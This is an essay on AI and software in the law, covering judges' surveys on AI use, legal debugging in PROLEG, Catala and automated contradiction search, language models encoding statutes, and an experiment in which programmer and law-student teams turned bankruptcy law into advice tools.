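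Schild and Zeleznikow (2008), in *Comparing sentencing decision support systems for judges and lawyers*, argue that sentencing has also been a poor field for decision support because it is mainly concerned with consistency of process rather than outcome. Judges follow a consistent process if they all consider the same kinds of fact, such as the harm done and any earlier convictions, even if their sentences differ. An information system compares the sentences, so it may measure a kind of consistency that many judges do not regard as the important one. A prisoner serving two years longer than someone who did much the same thing is likely to care more about consistency of outcome.

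### What judges say now

The American survey by Jaitley and colleagues gives the clearest recent numbers. The five researchers, one of them a federal judge, drew a random sample of 502 from a list of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeal judges, keeping the four groups in proportion. They sent out a questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) responded. Of these, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, while 19.6% did so monthly and 19.6% rarely. The respondents were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary.

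The survey's main weakness is that 390 judges did not answer. The reported margin of error, about nine percentage points, covers only random sampling error, so it is reliable only if the judges who replied resemble those who did not. If none of the missing judges had used AI, the true share of users in the sample would be about 14%, and if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, while others may have preferred not to admit using it, and nobody knows which effect was larger. Response rates also varied, from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeal judges, only six of whom replied.

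The judges' descriptions of their AI policies for staff do not always show what they allow. A third permitted or encouraged AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. But one judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI barred staff from using it to generate the content of orders and opinions, while one who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, so the two offices may work in much the same way. In their comments, judges in every group tended to accept help with research or summaries and to resist help with legal analysis and drafting, though a few wanted AI for short routine orders.

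Judges throughout the survey worried about AI inventing material. One had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. Another judge's office had tried CoCounsel, a legal AI product, and then banned such tools for case research and decisions because the team thought the risks outweighed the benefits. That ban is better informed than one from a judge who has never tried the software, although AI products change quickly and an old test may not show how a new version performs. Some respondents also complained that they had few or no approved tools, and administrators had not offered AI training to 45.5% of judges.

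The British judges had similar experiences. One asked an AI about a familiar case, and it gave the opposite of the court's decision in language apparently taken from the judgment. Even so, the judges were more open to some kinds of automation than the history of sentencing systems would suggest. Several thought AI could recommend sentences or resolve small claims. One said human involvement in sentencing minor offences was "negative", because judges' personal preferences affected the result. Solovey and colleagues did not set out to represent the whole judiciary. Their groups included only one county court judge, although participants expected AI to save the most time in high-volume courts.

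For *Surveying Judges about artificial intelligence*, Martinho (2024) worked with Portugal's Supreme Court of Justice to survey judges from the lower courts upwards. Nine judges reviewed the questions beforehand. The respondents wanted training in the legal issues that AI raises, but were less open to changes in how they write or in their social role. They thought that high levels of automation would produce fair results only in the earlier stages of a case, and that people should still assess the evidence, analyse the arguments and make the decision. British and American judges favour nearly the same limits, although they work in a different legal tradition.

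### Justice or self-protection?

Judges have a professional interest in keeping their work, just as Alarie has a commercial interest in selling software. These interests are a reason to ask who would lose if a court ignored either side's argument, but they do not make the argument wrong.

If AI took over fact-finding, the parties would lose out. A parent who could lose a child to state care needs someone to decide carefully which witness is telling the truth. The right to a human hearing also protects the parties, and some evidence suggests that they value it. Martinho cites research by Yalcin and colleagues in which court users trusted human judges more than algorithms, especially in emotionally complex cases. But a British judge pointed out that most of the million and a half small money claims issued each year never reach a judge. AI would not deprive those claimants of a hearing.

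Some arguments for judges writing their own reasons are stronger than others. Reasons let the losing side see why it lost and decide whether to appeal, and writing them can reveal a mistake. A British judge also said that colleagues enjoy writing in their own style, which is understandable but does little for the parties. The case is also weaker for judges who already let clerks write their first drafts, because they need to explain why a clerk's draft is acceptable and a machine's is not. They cannot rely on authorship alone, since they wrote neither draft, but they could answer that a judge can train a clerk and question the clerk about a doubtful paragraph.

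Concern about losing skills could help protect litigants, but it could also justify keeping work that a machine could do well. One American judge observed that "the undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030". If those clerks never learn to analyse a case, they will be unable to catch a machine's errors, and litigants will suffer. The concern is more convincing from a judge who will consider uses of AI that preserve the skill. One otherwise worried respondent suggested asking AI for alternative conclusions only after the judge and clerks had reached their own.

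Judicial independence is the hardest reason for caution to assess, because it protects defendants from a government that would like longer sentences but also protects judges from awkward comparisons with colleagues. Judges have a strong case for refusing to let a ministry choose the data, but a much weaker one for objecting to anyone publishing the range of sentences, particularly given the large differences among American asylum judges' decisions. It is similarly hard to assess why judges override risk scores, because they may know a fact the score missed or may simply dislike being told what to do.

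Worries about invented cases and leaked documents depend on how well the tools work. Several judges said they would use AI once it was reliable, or once the courts had a secure version, which is hard to describe as defending a monopoly. Some of the British judges proposed an experiment in which only half the judges would receive AI assistance, and researchers would check whether those judges' decisions went to appeal less often. One participant joked that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. Appeal rates are also an imperfect measure, because a losing party who cannot afford an appeal may accept a bad decision.

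## Finding faults in legal rules by computer

Judges who would never let software decide a case might still welcome software that checks the law they apply. Statutes contain mistakes that can stay hidden until someone's case depends on them. Once someone has rewritten a provision as code, a computer can test it on thousands of possible cases, including ones the drafters never imagined. But the computer checks only the code, so a reported fault may be a translation error, which a programmer can fix the same day, or a fault in the law itself, which a court or legislature has to fix.

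There are three faults to keep apart:

1. Two provisions contradict each other, so the same facts give two answers.
2. The code departs from the statute, for example because a programmer overlooked an exception.
3. The provisions are consistent and the code follows them, but the literal result is one that a court would not accept.

A program can find a contradiction in legal rules without help if its code represents the rules faithfully. Someone has to read the statute to notice where the code departs from it, and only a person can say that a result is unacceptable.

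### Rules and exceptions in PROLEG

Legal debugging, which computer scientists in Japan proposed in 2019, is a method for finding the fault when a statute, read literally, gives an unacceptable result. It adapts a method for repairing software, in which the programmer knows what the program should have produced and answers questions about its intermediate results until the faulty part is found. In the legal version, the literal reading of the statute replaces the program, and the judge answers the questions.

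Someone first has to write the statute in a suitable language. One such language, PROLEG, is based on Prolog, the logic language used for the British nationality program, but its designers adapted it to how Japanese civil lawyers reason about what each side must prove. A PROLEG program consists of rules, each with a conclusion and a list of conditions, and exceptions, each naming a conclusion and something that defeats it. A rule applies if all its conditions hold and no exception to its conclusion holds.

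In Prolog, a programmer would add "and not approved" to each rule separately, whereas a PROLEG exception blocks every rule that leads to the same conclusion. This is closer to how statutes are drafted, with a general provision first and exceptions after it, but one new exception can change more than its author intended.

Some statements in the program are factual, meaning that no rule leads to them and they are true only if the court has found them true. All the others follow from rules. The method also requires that the rules not be circular, so that each set of facts produces exactly one set of conclusions.

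### The definition of a culprit

The intended interpretation, *I*, is the set of statements the judge would accept as true in the case, given the facts the court found. Nobody writes it down beforehand, and it emerges as the judge answers questions. A conclusion is "unexpected" if the program and the judge disagree about it.

One mistake can make many conclusions unexpected, because later conclusions build on earlier ones. The culprit is the point where the written rules part from the judge's view even if one grants the judge everything else. To define it, the method uses the idea of support: *I* supports a conclusion *p* if some rule for *p* has all its conditions in *I* and *I* contains no exception to *p*. A non-factual statement *p* is then a culprit in either of two situations:

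- *p* is in *I*, but *I* does not support it. The judge accepts something that no rule delivers.
- *p* is not in *I*, but *I* supports it. The rules deliver something that the judge rejects.

The search always ends at a culprit. Suppose the program derives *p* from a rule and the judge rejects *p*. If *p* is not the culprit, that rule must fail on the judge's version of the case, so the judge either rejects one of its conditions or accepts an exception that the program treated as absent. This gives a second disagreement, one step closer to the facts, and the same reasoning applies to it. The reasoning also works in reverse, when the judge accepts a conclusion that the program did not reach. Since the judge accepts the facts given to the program, and there are finitely many rules, none of which depends on its own conclusion even indirectly, the search must stop, and it can stop only at a culprit.

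### The tenant's son and Article 612

The developers' main example comes from a decision of Japan's Supreme Court. A tenant let his son use the leased house for a while, and the landlord cancelled the lease. Article 612 of the Civil Code forbids tenants from subletting without the landlord's approval, and lets the landlord cancel the lease if a tenant breaks this rule by allowing a third party to use the property. Read literally, the article made the cancellation valid.

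In PROLEG, the landlord can cancel the lease if four conditions hold: the lease was effective, the sublease was effective, someone used the property under the sublease, and the landlord declared the cancellation. The one exception is a sublease that the landlord approved. The program concludes that the landlord can cancel, and the judge rejects this. The debugger then goes through the conditions in the order a party would have to prove them, and then the exception. It skips the use of the property and the landlord's declaration because these are facts.

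| Question to the judge | Answer | Culprit | What the answer could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the lease count as effective? | No | The lease | The rules recognise a lease that they should not |
| If so, should the sublease count as effective? | No | The sublease | Letting a son stay is not subletting |
| If so, should the landlord count as having approved? | Yes | The approval | The rules on approval are too narrow |
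| The same question about approval | No | The cancellation | Article 612 lacks an exception |

The court's reasoning matches the last row. It accepted that there was a lease and an unapproved sublease, but held that a landlord cannot cancel the lease if the sublease does not harm the confidence between landlord and tenant. Adding "no abuse of confidence" as an exception to cancellation makes the program produce the same result as the court.

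The explanations in the second and fourth rows would both let this tenant keep the house, but they would set different rules for later cases. If the fault is in the meaning of "sublease", a tenant who lends the house to a trusted friend might still lose it, whereas the court's exception could protect that tenant too. The method is probably most useful for making a judge choose between these explanations.

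The repair also involves a choice about who bears the burden of proof. In the English translation that accompanies the example, the landlord cannot cancel without proving that the tenant destroyed the confidence between them. Under the PROLEG rule, however, if nobody proves anything about confidence, the exception fails and the landlord can cancel. The mismatch may come from the translation, but it would decide the outcome of a case with no evidence about confidence.

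The Supreme Court found the fault without a debugger, so the example shows how the search works but not whether the software would help a judge find such faults faster or more reliably.

### What the judge has to know already

Legal debugging treats the facts as settled before anyone questions the rules. Courts work in roughly that order, but here whoever writes the code decides what counts as a fact. The sublease program treats the son's use of the house as a fact. A judge might think that a son who stays for a while is not the kind of "third party" Article 612 covers, but the judge cannot say so in answer to any of the program's questions, so the search will identify something else as the fault.

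The judge also has to know the right result at the start, because the debugger begins from the judge's view that the cancellation is too harsh. This suits a judge who is sure of the outcome but not of the reason. It helps much less in a hard case, where the outcome is in dispute. If a panel splits 3–2, the two sides may give different answers and arrive at different culprits, and each culprit will be correct by definition. A judge who is content with the outcome never starts the search, even if two errors in the rules happen to offset each other.

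The order of the questions matters because the search stops at the first fault it finds. If a judge doubts that this was a sublease and also thinks Article 612 is too harsh, the debugger will find only the first problem, because correcting it is enough for the tenant to win.

A faulty rule can be repaired in several ways. At first, the developers' method built an exception from facts the existing rules ignored. In the sublease case, that might produce an exception for tenants' sons, which fits the case but is too specific to be good law. They later added two steps that generalise the new exception, using legal concepts already in the program. Another version starts from decided cases and rebuilds the rules so that applying them produces the reasons a court would give if it argued from those cases. These methods produce candidate rules, and someone with legal authority still has to choose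 one.

A repair can also cause new problems. Suppose protected tenants receive compensation unless they have behaved badly. Under the program's rules, a tenant is not protected, but the judge thinks the tenant should be protected and get no compensation. Changing the rules to protect the tenant would also grant the unwanted compensation. Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and Satoh (2021) analysed such side effects in *Effects of Legal Revision in PROLEG* so that PROLEG could prompt users to check for unintended changes.

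The most serious limit is that the debugger's output does not distinguish a fault in the statute from a mistake in encoding it. Suppose the person who encoded Article 612 forgot the exception for approved subleases, and a landlord who had given approval then tried to cancel. The judge would reject the cancellation but accept the lease and the sublease, and the debugger would identify the cancellation as the fault, just as it did in the real case. Someone would have to read Article 612 to discover that the statute was fine and the encoding was wrong.

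### Catala and the French family benefits

Merigoux and colleagues tried to make that reading easier. A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with the code for each paragraph beside it. In Section 121, the American home-sale rule, the $500,000 limit for certain couples comes in a later paragraph than the general limit of $250,000. In an ordinary program, the programmer would usually put both figures in one place, but in Catala the programmer writes the exception next to the paragraph that creates it, so that a lawyer can compare the code with the text. The team had found that in French agencies, lawyers write a plain-language description of the rules and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute.

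The team also produced a computer-checked proof that a central step in turning Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. The proof rules out one source of error, but it does not cover the translation from the statute to Catala, which people do.

To test the language, they encoded the calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. They then ran test cases through their program and the state's online simulator, and found no disagreement. The simulator had no option for a child in the care of social services, so they could not compare that case. They turned to the simulator's source code, which is public as part of a project called OpenFisca, and found that it wrongly applied the income cap on the benefit to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The project corrected the mistake after they reported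 it.

This was a real discrepancy between the code and the statute, and the team found it by close reading after comparing outputs had revealed nothing. Writing their own version had presumably taught them what to look for. A simulator only gives families an estimate of what to expect, so the error does not show that anyone received the wrong payment.

It is less clear whether lawyers can do this kind of reading. Merigoux and colleagues showed Catala code for part of Section 121 to 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed. They had secretly reversed one comparison in the code, from "at most" to "at least". After ten minutes of reading and fifteen minutes of questions, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said. Only two of the seven spotted the bug, so the other five were ready to certify code that was wrong. The team still found this very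 encouraging after such a short introduction, and the students were also reading unfamiliar foreign tax law.

### Alaska's ballots

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether code departs from a statute. *Counting by the Book* (Horowitz, 2026) examines Alaska's ranked-choice elections, in which the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those ballots pass to the voters' next choices. One voter in 2022 ranked Nick Begich first, second and third, and Sarah Palin fourth. A regulation requires officials to count a repeated candidate once and "disregard" the other marks. Another rule removes a ballot from the count after two skipped rankings in a row. If a disregarded mark becomes a blank, this voter skipped two rankings and the ballot is removed from the count. If the marks remain, the ballot passes to Palin when Begich drops out.

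Horowitz wrote one interpretation of the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that a counting program followed it. Because the state's own software is proprietary, Horowitz built a second model and varied its rules until it matched every figure in all 22 published multi-round reports. Across 115 contests, the two models treated 75 ballot records differently. Both produced the same winners, but such details can matter. In 2022, a wrong setting for mismarked ballots led officials in Oakland, California, to declare the wrong winner of a school board seat.

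The 75 ballots may not be errors. Horowitz argues that the statute's wording and the Alaska courts' preference for counting votes favour the first model, but this legal argument is open to dispute. The proof shows that the program follows the formal rules, but the link between those rules and the statute, Horowitz writes, "can only be judged by a reader". Comparing the formal rules with the model that matched the published results still narrowed a vague worry about secret code to a few specific questions, chiefly what "disregard" means in one regulation.

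### Searching for contradictions

Computers can help more when the fault is a contradiction. Consider a made-up tax with a rate of 20%, a reduced rate of 10% for incomes up to $10,000, and a rate of 15% for families with three or more children. A family with three children and an income below $10,000 qualifies for both lower rates, and no rule specifies which one applies. Catala reports a conflict if it is run on such a family, but someone has to think of testing that case.

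Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) automated that step in *CUTECat*. Their tool runs the program on one invented household and records each condition along the way, such as "income above $10,000" and "fewer than three children". It then reverses one condition and uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, to find a household that fits. Repeating this leads to the poor family with three children. The tool also picks round sums of money when it can, because a lawyer may want to check the result by hand.

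The tool generated 186,390 test households for the French housing benefits for tenants in under seven hours. It found one real conflict, involving people who share a bedroom with roommates. The rules treat a shared flat and a single rented bedroom differently, and these tenants fall under both provisions. Merigoux had already found the same conflict by hand. When he or his colleagues asked the public administrations what the rule should be, the officials thought the case unlikely and gave no answer.

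Goutagny and colleagues also planted 20 faults in the code, and the tool found all of them, in about half a second on average. But they planted only missing cases and conflicting exceptions, the kinds of fault the tool looks for, so the result is weaker than it sounds. If a programmer typed 12% instead of 10%, the program would run normally and the tool would report nothing. A lawyer would have to notice the wrong amount in one of the tests, and reading them all at a minute each would take more than 3,000 hours. Some of the invented households were also impossible, such as one placed in both an overseas territory and a housing zone that, as far as the team knew, includes no such territory.

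### A known contradiction in American tax law

The search for contradictions also depends on someone noticing that a phrase has two meanings. Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, worked on a contradiction in Section 121 that the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified. Suppose a husband has owned and lived in a house for years when his wife moves in, and a year later her job forces them to sell. She has lived there for only half of the two years that the section requires. The law then reduces the limit "under paragraph (1) or (2)", "whichever is applicable", but does not specify which paragraph applies. If each spouse has a separate limit, the couple can exclude $250,000 for him and $125,000 for her, or $375,000 together. If they share a joint limit of $500,000, they can exclude half of it,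 or $250,000. Tax regulations have since adopted the first reading, but the statute is still ambiguous.

The team used three prompts to ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the inconsistency. It succeeded with only one, in which the team quoted the words "whichever is applicable" and mentioned that they seemed inconsistent. Adding Prolog rules to the prompts did not improve this score. The team ran each prompt once in the main experiment, so one success in three is little evidence of how often the model would succeed.

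They then had GPT-4o write the section in Prolog and used a newer model, GPT-5, to compare the result with Lawsky's code. The first version had four serious errors, one of which was that it contained only the separate-limits reading and so could never have revealed a contradiction. Once the team had corrected the errors and put in both readings, the program reproduced the $375,000 and the $250,000 every time. When the team varied how long ago one spouse had last used the exclusion, the two readings gave different amounts for every period under 24 months and the same amount from then on.

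The program therefore calculated the consequences of an ambiguity that a person had found. Whether a contradiction appeared at all depended partly on the encoding, because Section 121 does not say how to combine the spouses' periods under a joint limit. The $250,000 figure comes from using the shorter period. In tests that counted in years, using the longer period gave $500,000, but using the average gave $375,000, and the contradiction disappeared. A drafter would find this useful, as long as nobody presented one of the three versions as simply "the statute".

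### Language models as encoders

Encoding a statute by hand is slow. The Catala team needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to cover about 15% of Section 121. If language models could write the code, legal debugging and automated testing might become practical for many more laws.

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an attempt to turn Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into a computer program. Article 6 lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. The team asked a customised ChatGPT-5 to gather related provisions, restate each ground as if-then rules and write a Prolog program that they could convert to PROLEG. After legal experts reviewed the rules, the team ran the program on a case in which a bank kept using a customer's data for marketing after the customer withdrew consent. The program correctly classified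 the processing as unlawful.

The experts' objections to the model's draft are more informative than this easy case. The model wrote that consent is not freely given if it is a condition for a service that does not require the data. The GDPR treats such a condition as one consideration among others, so the model turned a standard into a rule. It also narrowed a person's "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, and added a phrase about an "EU legal mandate" that is not in the relevant text. Repeated runs on the same article sometimes collected slightly different sets of related provisions. The study covers one article and one model, and it lists types of error without counting them. But a non-lawyer could easily miss these errors, since the draft looks tidy and the program runs.

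### When nine models encode the same law

One way to find such choices is to have several models encode the same provision and look for cases where they disagree. Vernie and Grabmair did this in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), using nine language models and ten provisions of EU law.

They explain the method with an invented rule. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, an expired retention period and a request for erasure, without saying whether one is enough. Let *b* stand for the legal basis, *p* for the expired period and *e* for the request. One version of the rule allows the organisation to keep the data if

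*b* and not (*p* or *e*),

and the other if

*b* and not (*p* and *e*).

Without a legal basis, both versions forbid keeping the data. With a legal basis, they disagree only when exactly one of the two grounds applies. The solver finds these disagreements and reduces each to the fewest conditions that force it. A language model then turns the result into a story that a lawyer can judge without reading any logic: a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period has expired, and the patient has not asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records?

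Real versions rarely use the same conditions, so Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, first matched the parts of the nine versions that expressed the same legal idea. The solver then compared each pair at the most detailed level the two had in common. Of 360 pairs, 304 overlapped enough for a useful comparison. About half of these gave the same answer in every case, and the others disagreed on anywhere from one pattern to more than 58,000. Versions with more structure in common did not have noticeably fewer disagreements, so a reviewer cannot judge how much two versions disagree by how similar they look.

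The most striking disagreement concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that infer a person's race from biometric data, such as the shape of the face. The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the test scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. Four models' versions prohibited the system, four allowed it, and the ninth lacked the relevant choice. The four that allowed it treated law enforcement as a separate exception, while the four that prohibited it also required the data to be lawfully acquired. Lawyers and campaigners dispute the structure of the same clause, so here the comparison identified a real problem in the law.

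Another disagreement came from a plain mistake by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms that they did not individually negotiate. Kimi's version protected them only if the business had drafted the term in advance and could not prove any negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair explain that the rule about proof is a procedural safeguard, and that Kimi wrongly made it an extra condition. Under Kimi's version, a gym could enforce a harsh clause because its manager had made up the wording on the spot.

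The solver reports both kinds of disagreement in the same way, so a lawyer has to tell them apart. Taking the majority answer would not help, since the models split evenly on the AI Act and a majority could share the same mistake. Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, both mistakenly treated drafting in advance as the definition of an unnegotiated term, although the directive gives it only as one situation in which a term always counts as unnegotiated. If all nine models had made this mistake, the comparison would not have revealed it.

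Some of the disagreement may also come from the set-up. The models were given only the article, without the official guidelines, related articles or case law that a lawyer would consult. Nobody could check the matching against a correct answer either, because lawyers might disagree about the matches too. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes like Kimi's, but they cannot remove ambiguities that the legislature left in the text.

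### What would show a benefit to courts

The evidence so far comes from decided cases, laws already in force and faults that researchers planted or already knew about. A stronger test would give judges or legislative drafters a set of provisions, some of them faulty, and let only half of them use the software. Researchers could then compare how many of the faults each group found and how many of its reported faults were real. Someone who neither built the tool nor encoded the law should choose the faults, because the Section 121 experiment shows how much easier it is to find a problem that someone has already described. Researchers should also report the hours spent on encoding.

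Legal debugging has to test the repaired rule as well as find the culprit. Other judges could apply the rule to later cases without knowing where it came from. If they often rejected its results, the debugger would have helped one judge write down a preference but would not have improved the law.

The work of encoding law makes some uses more plausible than others. A judge with a single sublease case can't realistically wait for someone to encode the Civil Code, and will usually see the missing exception without help. Drafters have more to gain because they can still change the text, and so do agencies that already run tax or benefit rules as code. Courts might then benefit indirectly from having fewer badly drafted provisions. They could also use a conflict that someone else's software has found. French officials could leave the question of the shared bedroom open because they thought it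 would rarely come up, but if two roommates sue over their housing benefit, a judge will have to answer it.

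## What happens when programmers and lawyers turn a statute into software

Before a computer can search a law for contradictions, someone has to translate it into code without changing its meaning. A common recommendation is to have a legal expert work alongside the programmers. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this recommendation by having 15 teams turn the same passage of American bankruptcy law into a small website. Only two of the websites gave correct and complete advice about the clearest part of the passage. A law student had helped build one, and two programmers had built the other on their own.

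### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy law

The experiment ran between April and December 2021. The 19 programmers were advanced students or recent graduates who had worked in the software industry, and the six legal experts were second- and third-year law students with some professional experience. Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student.

Everyone worked remotely and could search the internet. The teams first practised on a tool that tells newcomers whether to wear a coat. They had up to five hours for both tasks, and all finished early. Escher and colleagues recorded the screens and conversations and saved the code every 30 seconds, so they could often trace a mistake back to the conversation that caused it.

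The teams worked on part of Section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy cancels many of a person's debts, but this section lists exceptions. The excerpt covered student loans, family support such as alimony, and debts from fraud. A court can still cancel a student loan if repaying it would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependants.

The list works as a rule because every court considers each debt separately. If a woman owes child support, a student loan and a hospital bill, bankruptcy can erase the hospital bill but not the child support, and the loan depends on whether repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Undue hardship is a standard, and courts apply different tests for it. Most of the country uses the Brunner test, named after a 1987 case. The debtor must prove that repayment would make even a "minimal" standard of living impossible, that this will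 probably last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two federal appeal regions use a more lenient test based on all the relevant circumstances.

To test the tools, Escher and colleagues traced every path through each one and tried it on invented debtors with different combinations of debts. A tool passed if it gave correct advice on every listed type of debt the person had. Hardship has no single right answer, so they compared each tool's questions about it with the courts' two tests.

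### Mistakes in the clear part of the law

Thirteen of the 15 tools failed on the part of the statute that courts agree about. Several teams made up only of programmers thought that someone who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right" but decided it was what the text meant, and the mistake went into the tool. Others believed that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so a debtor who owed child support never reached the questions about student loans.

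The law students made no such mistakes when they talked about the law directly, but problems arose when they had to explain it to a programmer. In one mixed team, the law student said that a yes to the first question meant the section applied and the program was finished, while the programmer thought a yes led to the second question. To avoid more confusion, the law student drew a flowchart with the wording for each screen, and the programmer worked from that.

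The law student's flowchart stopped as soon as a debtor reported a fraud debt, so someone who also had a student loan would never learn that hardship might cancel the loan. The programmer then dropped some of the chart's messages and paths and added others. When an error appeared during testing, the programmer tried slightly different answers, saw no error and said the tool worked "completely fine". The law student agreed to submit it. Escher and colleagues could not tell whether the student had misunderstood the statute or had only drawn the flowchart badly.

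In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In another team, the law student did take part and noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question after an answer about student debt. The programmer pointed to their written outline and replied that any problem must be in the questions, and the team changed nothing.

In the successful pair of programmers, one partner at first wrongly thought that the types of debt depended on each other. The other looked up the section, found an explanation from a consumer-law charity and won the argument. In the successful mixed team, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked how the program's files fitted together, and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code. Extra time does not explain these results. The successful pair spent about an hour and a half on the main task, while the slowest pair took nearly four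 hours and was one of those that believed in the student-loan escape route.

One of the six mixed teams succeeded, as did one of the nine programmers-only teams. The experiment cannot show that lawyers make no difference, because one more success would have given the mixed teams three times the success rate of the programmers-only teams. It does show that having a legally trained partner does not guarantee correct software, even for an easy rule.

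### Stricter than the courts

The law students made more difference to how the teams handled "undue hardship", though not always for the better.

| What the team did with "undue hardship" | Programmers only (9 teams) | Mixed (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that every student debt survived | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user decide | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
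| Made the courts' tests stricter and more precise | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

None of the programmers-only teams recognised that the phrase was legally ambiguous. Three of them came across the Brunner test online but did not use it, because they thought being faithful to the law meant repeating its words. The borrowed definition was about employers, which should have been a warning.

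All six law students saw that the phrase needed interpretation, but most also thought a computer needed sharp categories. Several replaced Brunner's "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, which was roughly $30,000 for a household of four. A family of four with an income of $32,000 would fail that test, although many courts have cancelled loans for people above the line. Another team asked whether the debtor would be unable to afford food, water or "minimal basic necessities". Courts allow debtors a little more than that, such as a television or a pet.

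Three of the mixed teams used only the Brunner test, which Escher and colleagues count as a strict choice. This seems a smaller mistake than using the poverty line, which is wrong everywhere. Brunner is the law in most of the country, so these teams mainly needed to find out where the user lived.

Escher and colleagues ask whether putting a standard into code generally makes it harsher. Five teams are too few to tell. A fixed cutoff can also be generous, since a team could have set it at twice the poverty line. But a team in a hurry will probably use an existing number, and the best-known official number for hardship, the poverty line, is low.

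### How programmers and law students saw the task

Programmers spent a median of about 7 minutes on legal research, compared with about 31 for law students. Most programmers thought the words of the statute contained its meaning, and one remarked that it already had "if-statements built into it". They tended to look up single words, and one searched for "dependents" and ended up in tax law, which defines the word differently. The law students wanted to know how courts had applied the section. Five of the six used Westlaw or Lexis, and they checked that later courts had not overruled the cases they found.

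The programmers designed their tools for "users" and assumed these users knew about as much law as the programmers did. Two programmers who found the terms in the fraud clause unfamiliar wrote nine questions to help people work out whether they had committed fraud. The law students thought of clients with a legal history, and one pointed out that a person under a court order to pay restitution would know about the order. Law students were also more likely to suggest a next step, such as seeing a bank or a lawyer.

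The programmers treated a misstatement of the law as a bug. One thought the team's tool would be ready for the public once testing showed it had no bugs. The law students worried more about departures from legal practice, which can happen even when a program runs perfectly. One wrote that the team's program did not process enough information for anyone to make an informed decision. Ordinary bug testing would not catch the problem with the poverty line, because the program works as its designers intended.

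The law students made mistakes too, because they were unfamiliar with software. One wanted to drop a design with twelve possible responses, thinking it would take too much typing, when the programmer could produce all twelve with a few lines of code. The students also believed that computers can handle only sharp categories, which led to most of the harsh hardship tests.

Afterwards, Escher and colleagues asked participants whether they would put their tool on a public legal advice website. Sixteen of the 19 programmers and four of the six law students said yes. They then asked whether an overloaded court could use the tool to decide cases, with untrained clerks recording its output as the official result. Fifteen programmers and no law students said yes. At least 13 of those 15 programmers had helped build a faulty tool. Two of the programmers who said no had discussed the law at length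 with their partners, and one of the two was on the successful mixed team.

The law students were right to be more cautious about deciding cases, but they may have been too relaxed about giving advice. At least three of them were willing to publish a faulty tool. Someone who loses in court can appeal, while a debtor who reads on a website that student loans always survive bankruptcy may never go to court.

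### Professional teams

The participants were young, worked together for a few hours and did not have to follow a professional firm's testing routine. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at legal hackathons and small non-profits. They warn against applying the results to a product like TurboTax, whose makers have had decades to improve it, or to countries that rely less on precedent. The law students were not asked to advise the same invented debtors in person, so the experiment does not show whether the software was worse than the advice it would replace.

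Even so, Escher and colleagues want policymakers to treat mistranslation as endemic in legal software. Fifteen short sessions are not enough to establish that, but failures in real systems make it more plausible. Colorado's benefits software contained a question asking applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in none of the relevant law. But a case like this doesn't show how often professionals make such mistakes, or why.

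*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a study of a professional team. It describes an Australian project that began in May 2021 to encode a law on the design and sale of financial products. Three legally trained coders first encoded what they could from the law's wording alone and listed the ambiguities. Legal academics then gathered background material on each ambiguity. Realta Logic, a compliance software company, decided how to resolve them, and the coders put its decisions into the program. The company funded the work, and its two founders are among the paper's authors.

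These coders noticed details that a hurried programmer would probably miss. For example, an almost identical clause about products on offer to retail clients appears in both a ban and a record-keeping duty, and the coders encoded the two separately because their purposes were different. They had more trouble with a requirement that a company define a product's target market so that it is "reasonable to conclude" that the product would probably suit those customers. They could repeat these words in code, but this was of limited use to a business, much like the bankruptcy tools that repeated "undue hardship".

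The team therefore turned to the financial regulator's guide, which calls for "objective, tangible parameters". The Act contains no such requirement, and Australian courts have held that regulatory guidance has no legal effect. A program that treated the guide as law could hold companies to a stricter standard than Parliament set. A cautious company might be happy with that, but a software vendor would have chosen the standard instead of a court.

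Burdon and colleagues explain their choices with three mindsets from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. Someone with a technocratic mindset looks for a technical solution, which in the researchers' experience goes with reading the text literally. A coherentist tries to fit the code to the rest of the law, including court decisions. Someone with a regulatory-instrumental mindset focuses on the rule's purpose and so consults the regulator's guidance. The researchers found that no single mindset was enough for this law and recommend combining all three.

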